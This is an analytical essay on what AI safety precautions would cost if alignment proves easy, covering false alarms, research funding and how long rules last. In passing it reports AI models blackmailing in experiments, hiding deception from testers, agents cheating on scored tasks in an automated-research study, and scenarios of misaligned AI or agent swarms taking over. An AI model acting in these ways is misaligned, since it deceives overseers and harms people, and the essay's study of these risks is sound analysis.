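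The obvious weakness in this argument is that a larger market share doesn't necessarily bring political power. After the GDPR, the two largest vendors' combined share of the whole market for website services rose from 9.8% to 10.5%. That may have raised advertising prices, but it didn't threaten anyone's liberty. A safety rule that reduces the number of strong AI developers from six to five is similarly unlikely to end democracy. The worry is more serious for measures that would leave one or two companies, or one government project, with capabilities that nobody else could match for years.

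Some concentration would happen without any safety rule, because the leading companies already have the advantages Frosst lists: computing power, capital and distribution. Only the concentration that a precaution adds should count against it, and some precautions may reduce concentration. Besides annual audits, SB 315 requires public reports on new models and protects employees who raise safety concerns. These requirements make it harder for a company's owners to misuse an obedient AI in secret, so they keep some of their value even if the AI never needed monitoring.

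## Do warnings that do not come true cost their authors credibility?

If alignment turns out to be easy, people may stop believing the researchers and companies that publicly warned that it might be hard. That would matter because many of them also warn that AI could help people make biological weapons or help a small group seize power, which could happen even if alignment is easy. Public warnings don't stop anyone from building or selling an AI system, so they don't delay benefits or protect large companies from competition.

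### How false alarms lose listeners

Suppose a listener can't tell whether a forecaster is good, with warnings that come true 30% of the time, or an alarmist, with warnings that come true 5% of the time. The listener thinks the two are equally likely, and so gives the first warning a 17.5% chance of being right. Each failed warning makes it more likely that the forecaster is an alarmist. After five failures in a row, the listener thinks there is an 18% chance that the forecaster is good, and gives the sixth warning a 9% chance of being right. If acting on a warning is worthwhile only when the danger is above 10%, the listener acts on the first five warnings and ignores the sixth.

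If each of a good forecaster's warnings has a 30% chance of coming true, there is about a one in six chance that the first five won't, and the sixth would still have a 30% chance of being right. A listener who dismisses the sixth warning because of the first five is reasoning sensibly from the record but is still mistaken.

More careful forecasting can't remove this problem, because the right number of false alarms depends on the stakes. Someone who recommended the one-year pause from the earlier example each time the chance of a hard world reached the 3% threshold would be giving good advice, even though alignment would turn out to be easy about 97 times in 100.

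Meteorologists value forecasts with a model in which people compare the cost of protecting themselves with the loss they would otherwise expect. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) adds listeners' impatience to this model. A warning is worth something only if people act on it, and past false alarms may make them less willing to. A forecaster with impatient listeners should therefore wait for somewhat stronger evidence before warning them.

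### Tornadoes, hurricanes and icy roads

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the rate varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people protect themselves less where false alarms are more common. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and expected injuries 14 to 32% higher in areas where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher.

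Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but didn't observe how people responded to warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people soon after 17 storms or storm warnings between 2008 and 2010. Nearly two thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of the warnings in most of these areas were false. People in counties with more false alarms didn't notice the difference, but they were less likely to act. The results imply that a ten-percentage-point increase in the false-alarm rate reduces the odds of taking any protective action by 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by 39%.

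The response rate to Trainor and colleagues' survey was only 11%, and they urged caution, partly because it is unclear how false alarms that people don't notice could change what they do. By contrast, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found that neither the actual false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people protected themselves. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves. But the average false-alarm rate was about 87%, and 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false. With so few people living in places with accurate warnings, the surveys could easily have missed a benefit from accuracy.

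American forecasters have become slower to issue tornado warnings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. They raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. Simmons told the newspaper that he saw merit in reducing false alarms. But in his study with Sutter, false alarms and the length of notice affected casualties about equally, so forecasters could not save lives simply by trading one for the other.

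A false alarm can also damage trust without changing what people do. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered nearly identical coastal evacuations for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, and both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) reports a survey of 271 residents of two South Carolina towns, which Dow and Susan Cutter carried out less than two weeks after Fran. Despite the first false alarm, evacuation rose from 42% for Bertha to 60% for Fran, the stronger storm. Few of those who said they would stay next time blamed the false alarms.

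But residents no longer relied much on officials. Between 15 and 18% named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source of information, compared with 6 to 8% for the governor's office. Dow concluded that officials had lost a good deal of credibility. The interviews took place after both storms, though, so they can't show how much residents had trusted the governor beforehand.

An experiment can control how often warnings fail. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had 354 students decide each day whether to spend $1,000 on salting a town's roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the roads froze. A computer advised them, giving some groups more false alarms than others. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) reports that students followed the advice less, trusted it less and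 made worse decisions when 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were.

However, the group with the fewest false alarms did no better. Its computer issued warnings only when the chance of ice was at least 40%, so it missed 11 of the 18 freezes. Telling students the probability of a freeze along with the advice improved their decisions and made them more likely to follow the advice. This worked better than reducing false alarms.

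The reasons for false alarms may matter more than their number. In Trainor's survey, 41% of people described a false alarm as a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, and 35% as a warning without good cause, in some cases a lie. The hurricanes that missed South Carolina were real storms that hit elsewhere. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes a worse case in Carnation, a small American town where an evacuation alarm kept going off and only the mayor went to the evacuation site each time.

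The July attack on Hugging Face therefore probably makes warnings about AI more believable, even though it caused no catastrophe, because the public could see that a real event had prompted the alarm.

### The 1976 vaccination campaign

In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that resembled the 1918 pandemic virus. Tests suggested that about 200 others on the base had caught it. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. By October, when vaccination began, nobody had found the virus spreading among people outside the base, and the pandemic never came. About 45 million people had received the vaccine by December, when the government stopped the campaign because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people, or about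 450 in all, and about 30 of those patients died.

The campaign proved unnecessary, but it could still have been a reasonable decision in March. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each killed about 100,000 Americans. If the vaccine could have halved such a toll, it would have saved 50,000 lives, so a one in 1,700 chance of a pandemic would have been enough to justify 30 deaths from the side effect. Officials didn't know about the side effect in advance, but the decision could have been reasonable even if they had.

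Mass vaccination against swine flu was harder to justify in October 1976, after months without an outbreak. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the program for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They found that officials had been overconfident in theories based on little evidence, and had treated making the vaccine and giving it as one decision. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked in March what evidence would justify storing the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody pursued his question.

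David Sencer, who ran the Centers for Disease Control and had pushed for the campaign, lost his job in 1977. The effect on the public's trust is harder to measure, because someone who refused a flu vaccine afterwards might have stopped believing the warnings, or might have believed them but feared the side effects more than the flu.

### When successful repairs look like a false alarm

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could have read 2000 as 1900. The US Department of Commerce estimated that fixing this would cost Americans about $100 billion. When 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures, many people concluded that the warnings had been exaggerated. But there would also have been few serious failures if the danger had been real and engineers had fixed the programs in time.

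The best evidence that repairs mattered comes from systems that engineers had not repaired or had repaired badly. A few days before the new year, card terminals in thousands of British shops rejected payments because they could not handle dates in 2000. A computer at a hospital in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The Pentagon lost data from some spy satellites for several days because of a faulty repair.

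Countries such as Italy and South Korea, which critics accused of preparing too little for Y2K, also had few serious problems. The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the spending was wasted and that many organisations could have waited to fix faults as they appeared. But countries that started late could use corrections that software companies had already made for other customers. Repairs clearly prevented some failures, but nobody knows how much of the $100 billion spent was necessary.

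Engineers preparing for Y2K could set a test computer's clock forward to 2000 and see what broke, but alignment researchers can't run a similar test on a model more capable than any that exists. They can only test current models for faults, such as the blackmail seen in experiments, which Anthropic trained away in 2025. Someone who first used a chatbot in 2026 might think the earlier reports of blackmail were hype, because the models they know don't do it.

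### GPT-2, the pause letter and AI 2027

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had built and published a model of about the same size. GPT-2 looks harmless by today's standards, and critics still cite OpenAI's decision to withhold it when a company holds a model back.

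OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 concerned misuse, and the company called its decision to hold back the full model an experiment. Newspapers reported that the model was "too dangerous to release", a stronger claim than OpenAI had made. The episode did not stop Anthropic from holding back Mythos in 2026, although its co-founder Dario Amodei had been a senior researcher at OpenAI and one of GPT-2's creators.

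In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major company paused. NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI* (2026) notes that Musk backed the letter. He founded his own AI company the same year. The letter did not predict when a catastrophe would happen, but people now often treat the six months as such a prediction.

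Amodei did not support a slowdown in 2023. According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), he explained in September 2026 that models in 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, and that the situation was now "totally different". On this view, the concern behind the letter was justified, but its request came too early. Staying out of the 2023 campaign may also help Amodei now, because he has made one fewer warning that did not come true.

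The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was much more specific. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and in one of its two endings a misaligned superintelligence kills almost everyone by 2030. In early 2026, the group graded its predictions for 2025. It found that progress on the things it could measure had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of its other predictions were on track. At that pace, the 32 months from publication to the end of 2027 would take about 49 months, putting the events of late 2027 in the spring of 2029.

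Authors who grade themselves can choose lenient standards, and a grade for 2025 doesn't show whether later predictions will come true. Amodei wrote that AI progress had become "drastically faster" since the summer of 2026. But AI 2027 made claims precise enough to grade, unlike the 2023 letter. Its title also caused trouble for its authors. They had chosen 2027 as the most likely single year, though their median estimates were later. When Kokotajlo gave a later date, The Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed the possible destruction of humanity.

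Americans don't seem to have become less worried about AI as these dates moved or passed. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. The question covers jobs, privacy and much else, so the answers are only weak evidence about trust in warnings of misaligned AI.

### The charge of fearmongering

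Critics dismissed the September 2026 calls for a slowdown almost immediately. Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the fears "made up" and Chinese officials called them "fearmongering". President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) reports that he also called the idea that AI could destroy the world a "hoax".

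Others suspected that the leading companies wanted protection from competitors. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supported independent evaluations of AI models but wrote that "preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective". The critics had interests too. Nvidia sells chips and might sell fewer in a slowdown, and the Chinese government wants its own developers to catch up.

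These charges were about Amodei's motives. They could not rest on a failed prediction, because the time he had named had not yet come. In the example of the five failed warnings, a listener who suspects a commercial motive and initially sees only a 10% chance that the forecaster is good would give the first warning a 7.5% chance of being right and ignore it. A company that profits from its warnings can therefore lose an audience before any of them has proved wrong.

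Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic helped start the dispute, is harder to accuse of this because he gave up his job. He warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Tom's Hardware objected that he offered no documents and did not specify how this would happen. Without such details, outsiders can hardly tell before 2030 whether his warning is becoming more or less likely to come true.

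Amodei's warning changed as the press repeated it. In Sharma's account, he wrote that within six to 12 months, without sufficient safeguards, AI could become capable of directing swarms of agents that take control of large parts of the internet. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that swarms could take over the internet in as little as six months, and Business Today's *Machine vs. man* (2026) reported that agents could do so within six months. If nothing has happened by mid-March 2027, many readers may think Amodei was wrong, although his warning covered another six months and was about what AI could do if safeguards were too weak.

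### Sceptics who were wrong

People who expected little from AI have also made bad forecasts. In early 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. An OpenAI model answered such questions correctly within a year. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave AI on average about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

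These mistakes seem to have done little harm to the sceptics' credibility. LeCun has since found investors for a company based on his doubts about language models, and researchers still ask superforecasters when they expect advanced AI. LeCun shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that helped make modern AI possible, so one bad forecast is a small part of his reputation. People who warn about AI may also have achievements that protect their reputations when a prediction fails. But if listeners mostly ignore track records, they will give those people little extra credibility for being right.

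### Which kind of warning risks least

A warner can predict a catastrophe by a given date, state a probability, or say what should happen if a particular sign appears. Suppose a listener gives a 50% chance each to the warner's view and the view of a sceptic who puts the chance of human extinction from AI this decade at 0.1%. The table shows the listener's confidence in the warner if humanity survives the decade.

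| Warning | Confidence after a quiet decade | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "AI will kill everyone by 2030" | 0% | One quiet date refutes it |
| "There is a 50% chance" | 33% | Headlines may drop the number |
| "There is a 10% chance" | 47% | Listeners may hear "probably not" |
| "If we see X, we should do Y", and X never appears | 50% | X may stay hidden until it is too late |

Business Today reports that Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction from misaligned AI within the decade at more than 10%. If humanity survives the decade, that would hardly count against him, but it would not show that he was right either. His estimate is therefore persuasive mainly to people who already trust his judgement.

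*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) compared probabilities with plain advice in a game where players chose 100 times between paying a fixed cost and risking a loss of 100 tokens. Probabilities were better at getting players to depart from their usual choice when the forecast called for it. Plain advice to depart from that choice lost more of its influence after false alarms, because it sounded certain. Players who saw both got most of the benefit of each. Explaining how the advice worked had little effect.

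This supports giving a probability with a recommendation, but the evidence comes from games in which players saw the result after every round. People can't get 100 rounds of feedback on warnings about superintelligence, and experts disagree on the probability.

Warnings that name a sign to look for avoid much of that disagreement, because people who disagree about the probability can still agree on what would change their minds. Companies can also turn such warnings into conditional commitments. Alexander asked about such a sign in 1976, and an answer might have kept the vaccine in storage. If Amodei had announced in 2023 which abilities would make him favour a slowdown, critics would have found it harder to call his later change of mind a sales tactic.

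A warning that calls for action only if a certain sign appears depends on people seeing that sign in time. Models are getting better at telling when they are being tested, so "if a model deceives its testers" is a poor sign if the most dangerous models would also be the best at hiding their deception. Such a warning also gives people no reason to start work before the sign appears, and a new safety agency or a treaty may take years to set up. For measures like those, someone has to ask for action based on a probability alone and accept that the warning will probably look like a false alarm.

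## What is lost if researchers and money go to the wrong safety work?

Safety research uses money and skilled people, though it doesn't delay products or keep anyone out of a market, and its value doesn't depend on the public believing a warning. If alignment turns out to be easy, some researchers will have spent years on dangers that never appeared, while other dangers got too little attention.

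### The size of the field

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the public grant-making platform Manifund, lists the main charitable funders of AI safety. The 13 funders in its table gave about $0.57 billion in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals count some money twice because funders give to each other, and some of the 2026 figures are only targets. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of the 2026 total, but by November it had not published a list of its AI safety grants.

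More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reported committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and building up the field. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it for AI, according to Tom's Hardware. That is nearly $400 for every dollar of that year's safety grants. If all those grants went to work that proved unnecessary because alignment was easy, the waste would come to about 23 cents for each person alive. The comparison with capital spending is loose because the grant total leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety teams.

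The safety field is also short of people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 400 in total in 2022. The figure for each organisation is an intuitive guess based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. One reader noticed that each new edition had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the technical count was still 50 to 100% too low. Another reader, who works at a Cambridge institute listed as having 25 people, said that many of them study other questions.

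The counts also depend on what qualifies as safety work. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has raised $8 billion, according to *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026). That is more than four times the year's safety grants. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), based on several weeks of mapping the field, reports that the company's entire public output was a job application link and a 217-word manifesto.

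### Why a researcher's time may be worth more than the money

*Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* suggests, as a very rough rule, that doubling the available time doubles progress on alignment, while doubling the number of trained experts multiplies progress by only about 1.4, the square root of two. A delay that doubled the available time would also let the number of experts double, so progress would be about 2.8 times as great. Matching that with money alone would take eight times as many experts. Safety spending was at most $0.2 billion a year when the essay was written, so it recommended $1.6 billion.

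If the 2026 forecasts hold, funders have already passed that figure, but the number of trained people has not risen eightfold. The technical field had been growing by about 21% a year, and at that rate an eightfold increase would take about 11 years. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". An experienced researcher who spends three years on the wrong problem cannot get that time back, even if funders replace the wasted grant the next year.

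The loss also depends on what the researcher would otherwise have done. It would be small if they would have joined the many engineers already building AI products, but could be large if they would have worked on a problem that only a handful of people study.

### Failures that never arise

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an ideal goal-directed agent would reason, for example about whether to let people switch it off. It is part of the more theoretical side of AI safety, which used to dominate the field. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces the field's history as a series of events, of which foundations and strategy made up 67% between 2005 and 2013 but only 6% between 2024 and 2026.

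If systems trained on human text and feedback do what their developers intend, agent-foundations research is about machines that nobody builds. Some of its mathematics might still be used in decision theory or economics, but it would prevent no catastrophe. The waste would be small, because the 2025 count lists only eight people in active agent-foundations groups. One fund for research on corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction or shutdown) awarded just $132,000 in its first round, to eight of more than 100 applicants.

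If no model ever plots in secret, work on tests for hidden plotting would keep more of its value than work on cures. A well-designed test that finds nothing is still useful, because nobody can say with confidence that a failure is absent until somebody has looked for it. Years spent on a cure would be much closer to a total loss.

Interpretability research, which tries to read what goes on inside a neural network, would keep even more of its value if alignment turned out to be easy. Anthropic's low-compute misuse detector depends on it, and the company would still need that detector.

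### Work that companies would have done anyway

Reinforcement learning from human feedback was once partly a safety project and is now a standard step in building chatbots. *A genealogy of AI safety* describes it as having "won and dissolved into mainstream ML", and adds that research directions usually get absorbed and rarely die.

The technique is still just as useful, but product teams would probably have developed something similar. If so, safety researchers can take credit only for developing it sooner. If they were two years early, people got two more years of better-behaved chatbots, which, if alignment is easy, spared them some annoyance but did not prevent a catastrophe.

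Most of the recent growth in safety papers at the big machine-learning conferences comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. These researchers might have taken up the subject anyway, or the early specialists may have made it respectable enough for them to join.

Companies won't fix every fault on their own, however. Developers have a strong reason to stop AI agents from leaking private data or cheating on programming tasks, because customers will complain. They have less reason to stop chatbots from flattering customers, who may enjoy it. Work on flattery is therefore less likely to duplicate what companies would do anyway, even though it looks like ordinary product improvement.

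### Problems that remain when AI is obedient

Research on misuse, concentrated power and economic disruption keeps its full value if alignment is easy. The loss is the research on these problems that nobody does because the people who could do it are studying misalignment.

Work on concentrated power looks especially neglected. The 2025 count of technical organisations listed only one under lock-in, the danger that a bad arrangement of power becomes permanent, and it had two people. Interpretability groups had about 120. By the square-root rule, moving 20 people from interpretability to lock-in would slow interpretability research by about 9% and more than triple progress on lock-in. The rule is crude for a group of two, and many policy organisations also study power without using that label. But the gap is so wide that moving people from interpretability to lock-in still seems right.

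Misuse gets more attention. Manifund lists biological and cyber defence among the OpenAI Foundation's priorities, and BlueDot Impact, which trains and funds newcomers to the field, listed ten projects it wanted someone to take on, all in biosecurity. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* mentions two groups working on economic disruption, the Windfall Trust and the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which develop policies for spreading the gains from AI. The OpenAI Foundation is preparing a separate programme on the economy.

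Funders' financial interests may affect which safety work they support. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it is unlikely to fund research on limiting OpenAI's power. Coefficient Giving tries to avoid this problem by donating its stakes in for-profit AI companies to a malaria charity by default, which keeps its policy grants independent of those companies' success.

### Staying away for fear of speeding AI up

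Some people who worry about AI avoid work that might make it arrive sooner. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, according to Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Others decline jobs at leading labs or keep secret the research ideas that might also make AI more capable.

Critics think this reluctance does more harm than good, whatever one believes about slowing AI down. They argue that the leading companies will exist anyway, with fewer staff who care about safety and perhaps fewer alignment researchers, and that researchers who don't publish can't build on each other's work. The critics also suspect that people fear causing harm more than they value preventing it, and so take a vague chance of speeding AI up more seriously than an equally vague chance of making it safer.

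Defenders answer that time is useful for safety, so people should weigh the loss of it case by case. Some jobs do a lot for safety while speeding AI up very little, and others do the reverse. Researchers can also work privately on an idea that AI developers are bound to discover eventually, then discuss it openly once somebody else has published it. Many defenders also believe that the world would be better off if the big AI companies had never existed.

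Under the square-root rule, if 1,000 people already work on making a company's models more capable, one more speeds up their work by about 0.05%, or roughly four hours a year. That seems too small to justify the worry for most employees. The worry is more reasonable for someone with an idea that every company would copy.

If alignment is easy, faster progress mostly brings benefits sooner, so safety-minded people's reluctance to work at AI companies protects nobody from misaligned AI. It still does damage, because it keeps out employees who may refuse to help an owner misuse an obedient system.

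Researchers can also have influence by leaving. Jacob Coxon was one of hundreds of similar researchers at AI companies, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, but within days of his resignation the heads of rival laboratories had agreed on the need to slow down, which he could hardly have achieved by staying.

Amodei describes the same conflict for Anthropic. He thinks the company can push competitors harder towards safer practices when it leads the field, but admits that leading also speeds up the field. He claims that Anthropic's record vindicates this strategy. Outsiders can't check his claim, because nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic.

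### Anthropic's transfers

In 2026 Anthropic moved far more people towards safety than most safety organisations employ. About 150 product engineers moved in August, after the summer's break-ins. According to Mathur, Amodei announced in November that dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. They include some of the company's senior technical leaders. In the 2025 count, Anthropic had only 40 technical safety researchers.

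If alignment is easy, the main loss is whatever the transferred staff would otherwise have built, probably somewhat better models somewhat sooner. Much of their new work would still be useful. The company is replacing outside software with its own to make its systems harder to attack, and moving sensitive research into more secure computing clusters. It hasn't said how many of the transferred staff work on alignment itself.

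The transfers are also easy to reverse. An engineer can go back to training models after six months on monitoring, and loses less than a student who spends five years on a doctorate about a failure that never arises.

### Cheap automated researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had found ways to reduce ten common alignment failures, including deception, flattery and cheating on tasks. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes the experiment. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour.

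A separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one that the method closed. It was zero if any test showed no improvement, and the program disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in technical safety had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

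An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents running for 48 hours therefore cost at most $960 per failure, not counting the chips that train the models.

The comparison favors the agents because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the average human proposal closed 20%, but the best human proposal came much closer to the agents' result. Anthropic was also assessing its own product. A monitor using the same model as the agents found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of their work. The researchers did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training.

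In another test, closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap. Anthropic's own training process had closed 72% of it in the released model.

These results make some human expertise less valuable. Someone who starts specialising today in training models not to flatter may soon compete with agents that do it for a few hundred dollars. Earlier specialists' work was still useful, because the agents mostly refined methods from the published literature. On flattery, 98% of their proposals used a single published technique.

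Expertise in problems whose solutions nobody can score, such as supervising an AI whose work people can't check, may become more valuable. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public tests partly because an agent's mistakes are harder to catch without one. People also still have to choose the tests and decide what those tests fail to measure.

Automation therefore raises the stakes for human researchers who stay in alignment, because the problems left to them are the ones that matter most if alignment is hard and may not matter at all if it is easy. Misuse and concentration of power seem like better problems to work on for anyone who expects alignment to be easy, since no benchmark can settle who should control a powerful AI.

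### Spreading the bets

Funders and researchers can plan for both easy and hard alignment. They can weight each research direction by how likely each case is and how much the work would matter in it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is hard, and 1,000 researchers can choose among three directions. The values in this table are invented.

| Direction | Value if easy | Value if hard | Weight | Researchers |
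| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preventing hidden plots | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | about 100 |
| Monitoring and sandboxes | 2 | 6 | 2.8 | about 200 |
| Misuse and concentrated power | 6 | 2 | 5.2 | about 700 |

The weight of monitoring, for example, is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8. To turn weights into numbers of people, we again assume that progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers. The last person to join a direction with weight w and n people then adds w/(2√n). The best division of researchers makes that amount equal in every direction, because otherwise someone could do more good by switching, so n is proportional to w².

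The next table compares this mix with two simpler plans. Each figure is a percentage of what the best plan for that world would have achieved.

| Plan | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone on hidden plots | 0% | 85% |
| Everyone on misuse and power | 95% | 17% |
| The weighted mix | 93% | 64% |

Compared with putting everyone on misuse and power, the mix does two percentage points worse in the easy world and 47 better in the hard one. The loss in the easy world is small because each direction has diminishing returns. If twice as many people always did twice as much, the best plan would be to put everyone on the direction with the highest weight.

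The result depends heavily on the invented values. If preventing hidden plots were worth 100 in the hard world instead of 10, research on them would get 92% of the researchers, even at a 20% chance of that world. The value should measure how much difference the research makes, so a threat to human survival doesn't by itself justify a value above 100. If alignment is so hard that no feasible amount of research would solve it, the value is close to zero again. Research on hidden plots is therefore worth most at middling difficulty, where the problem is serious but solvable.

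The amount of money available for safety work also depends on how AI develops. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026), the founder of Manifund, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years. Chen suspects that several big safety donors have much of their wealth tied up in AI. One commenter thought the chance was at least 10%, and another thought a crash might not matter much because safety funding would be far less useful if AI had stalled. That seems right for work on superintelligence, but criminals could still misuse existing AI.

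If the companies keep thriving, the budget could grow enormously. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) put the next wave of money at $40 billion a year, more than 20 times the grants expected in 2026. Anthropic's listing has since raised $81 billion, according to WPXI, but that money went to the company and its investors, not to charity. With so much money and so few trained people, a wrong guess about whether alignment will be easy would waste far more than 23 cents per person.

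## Would precautions be lifted once alignment was known to be easy?

If alignment turns out to be easy, researchers who worked on it can change fields and companies can resume paused training runs, but a law stays in force until someone repeals it, even if everyone who voted for it now opposes it. The total cost of an unneeded precaution is its yearly cost multiplied by the number of years it lasts, so a mild rule that nobody removes can waste more than a strict one that ends promptly.

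Suppose alignment is easy and experts need three years to establish this. From then on, the government has a fixed chance each year of lifting the rule. If that chance is one in two, the rule lasts another two years on average, and if it is one in 20, the rule lasts another 20 years on average. The costs in the table are invented.

| Rule | Cost per year | Yearly chance of lifting it | Average years in force | Average total cost |
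| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict, easy to lift | $10 billion | 1 in 2 | 5 | $50 billion |
| Mild, easy to lift | $4 billion | 1 in 2 | 5 | $20 billion |
| Mild, hard to lift | $4 billion | 1 in 20 | 23 | $92 billion |

In practice, the yearly cost of a precaution doesn't stay constant. Anthropic's classifiers became much cheaper to run with practice, so a rule requiring them would have cost less over time. How long a precaution lasts matters most for a pause. With Bostrom's figures, a 7% chance that a three-year pause never ended was enough to double its expected loss.

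### Why rules outlast their reasons

Officials usually risk more blame for lifting a rule too early, which could lead to a disaster and a public inquiry, than for keeping it too long. When a rule delays a better model that would have saved a patient's life, the patient's family doesn't know. Officials do sometimes suffer for too much caution. David Sencer lost his job after the 1976 vaccination campaign, but in that case reporters could interview people the vaccine had paralysed.

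Rules also create jobs, so if a law requires a yearly audit, the auditors will lobby to keep it, and by Stigler's argument few customers will bother to oppose them. Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes another obstacle, which lawyers call ossification. Changing a rule takes so many steps that agencies often can't or won't do it. Dickinson would mostly leave new technologies to general law, such as liability for harm, contract and criminal law. If alignment is easy, that would avoid a lot of waste. But courts mainly act after harm has occurred, which would be too late if a catastrophe killed everyone.

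A halt can also prevent people from gaining the experience that would show it was unnecessary. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different species. They had voluntarily stopped some of their experiments months earlier. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes one participant, Philippe Kourilsky, who asked how anyone could find out the real danger without experimenting and so taking some risk. Donald Fredrickson, who in July 1975 became director of the US National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research, writes in the preface to his memoir that the rules agreed at Asilomar "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to determine the actual risks.

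### What would show that alignment is easy?

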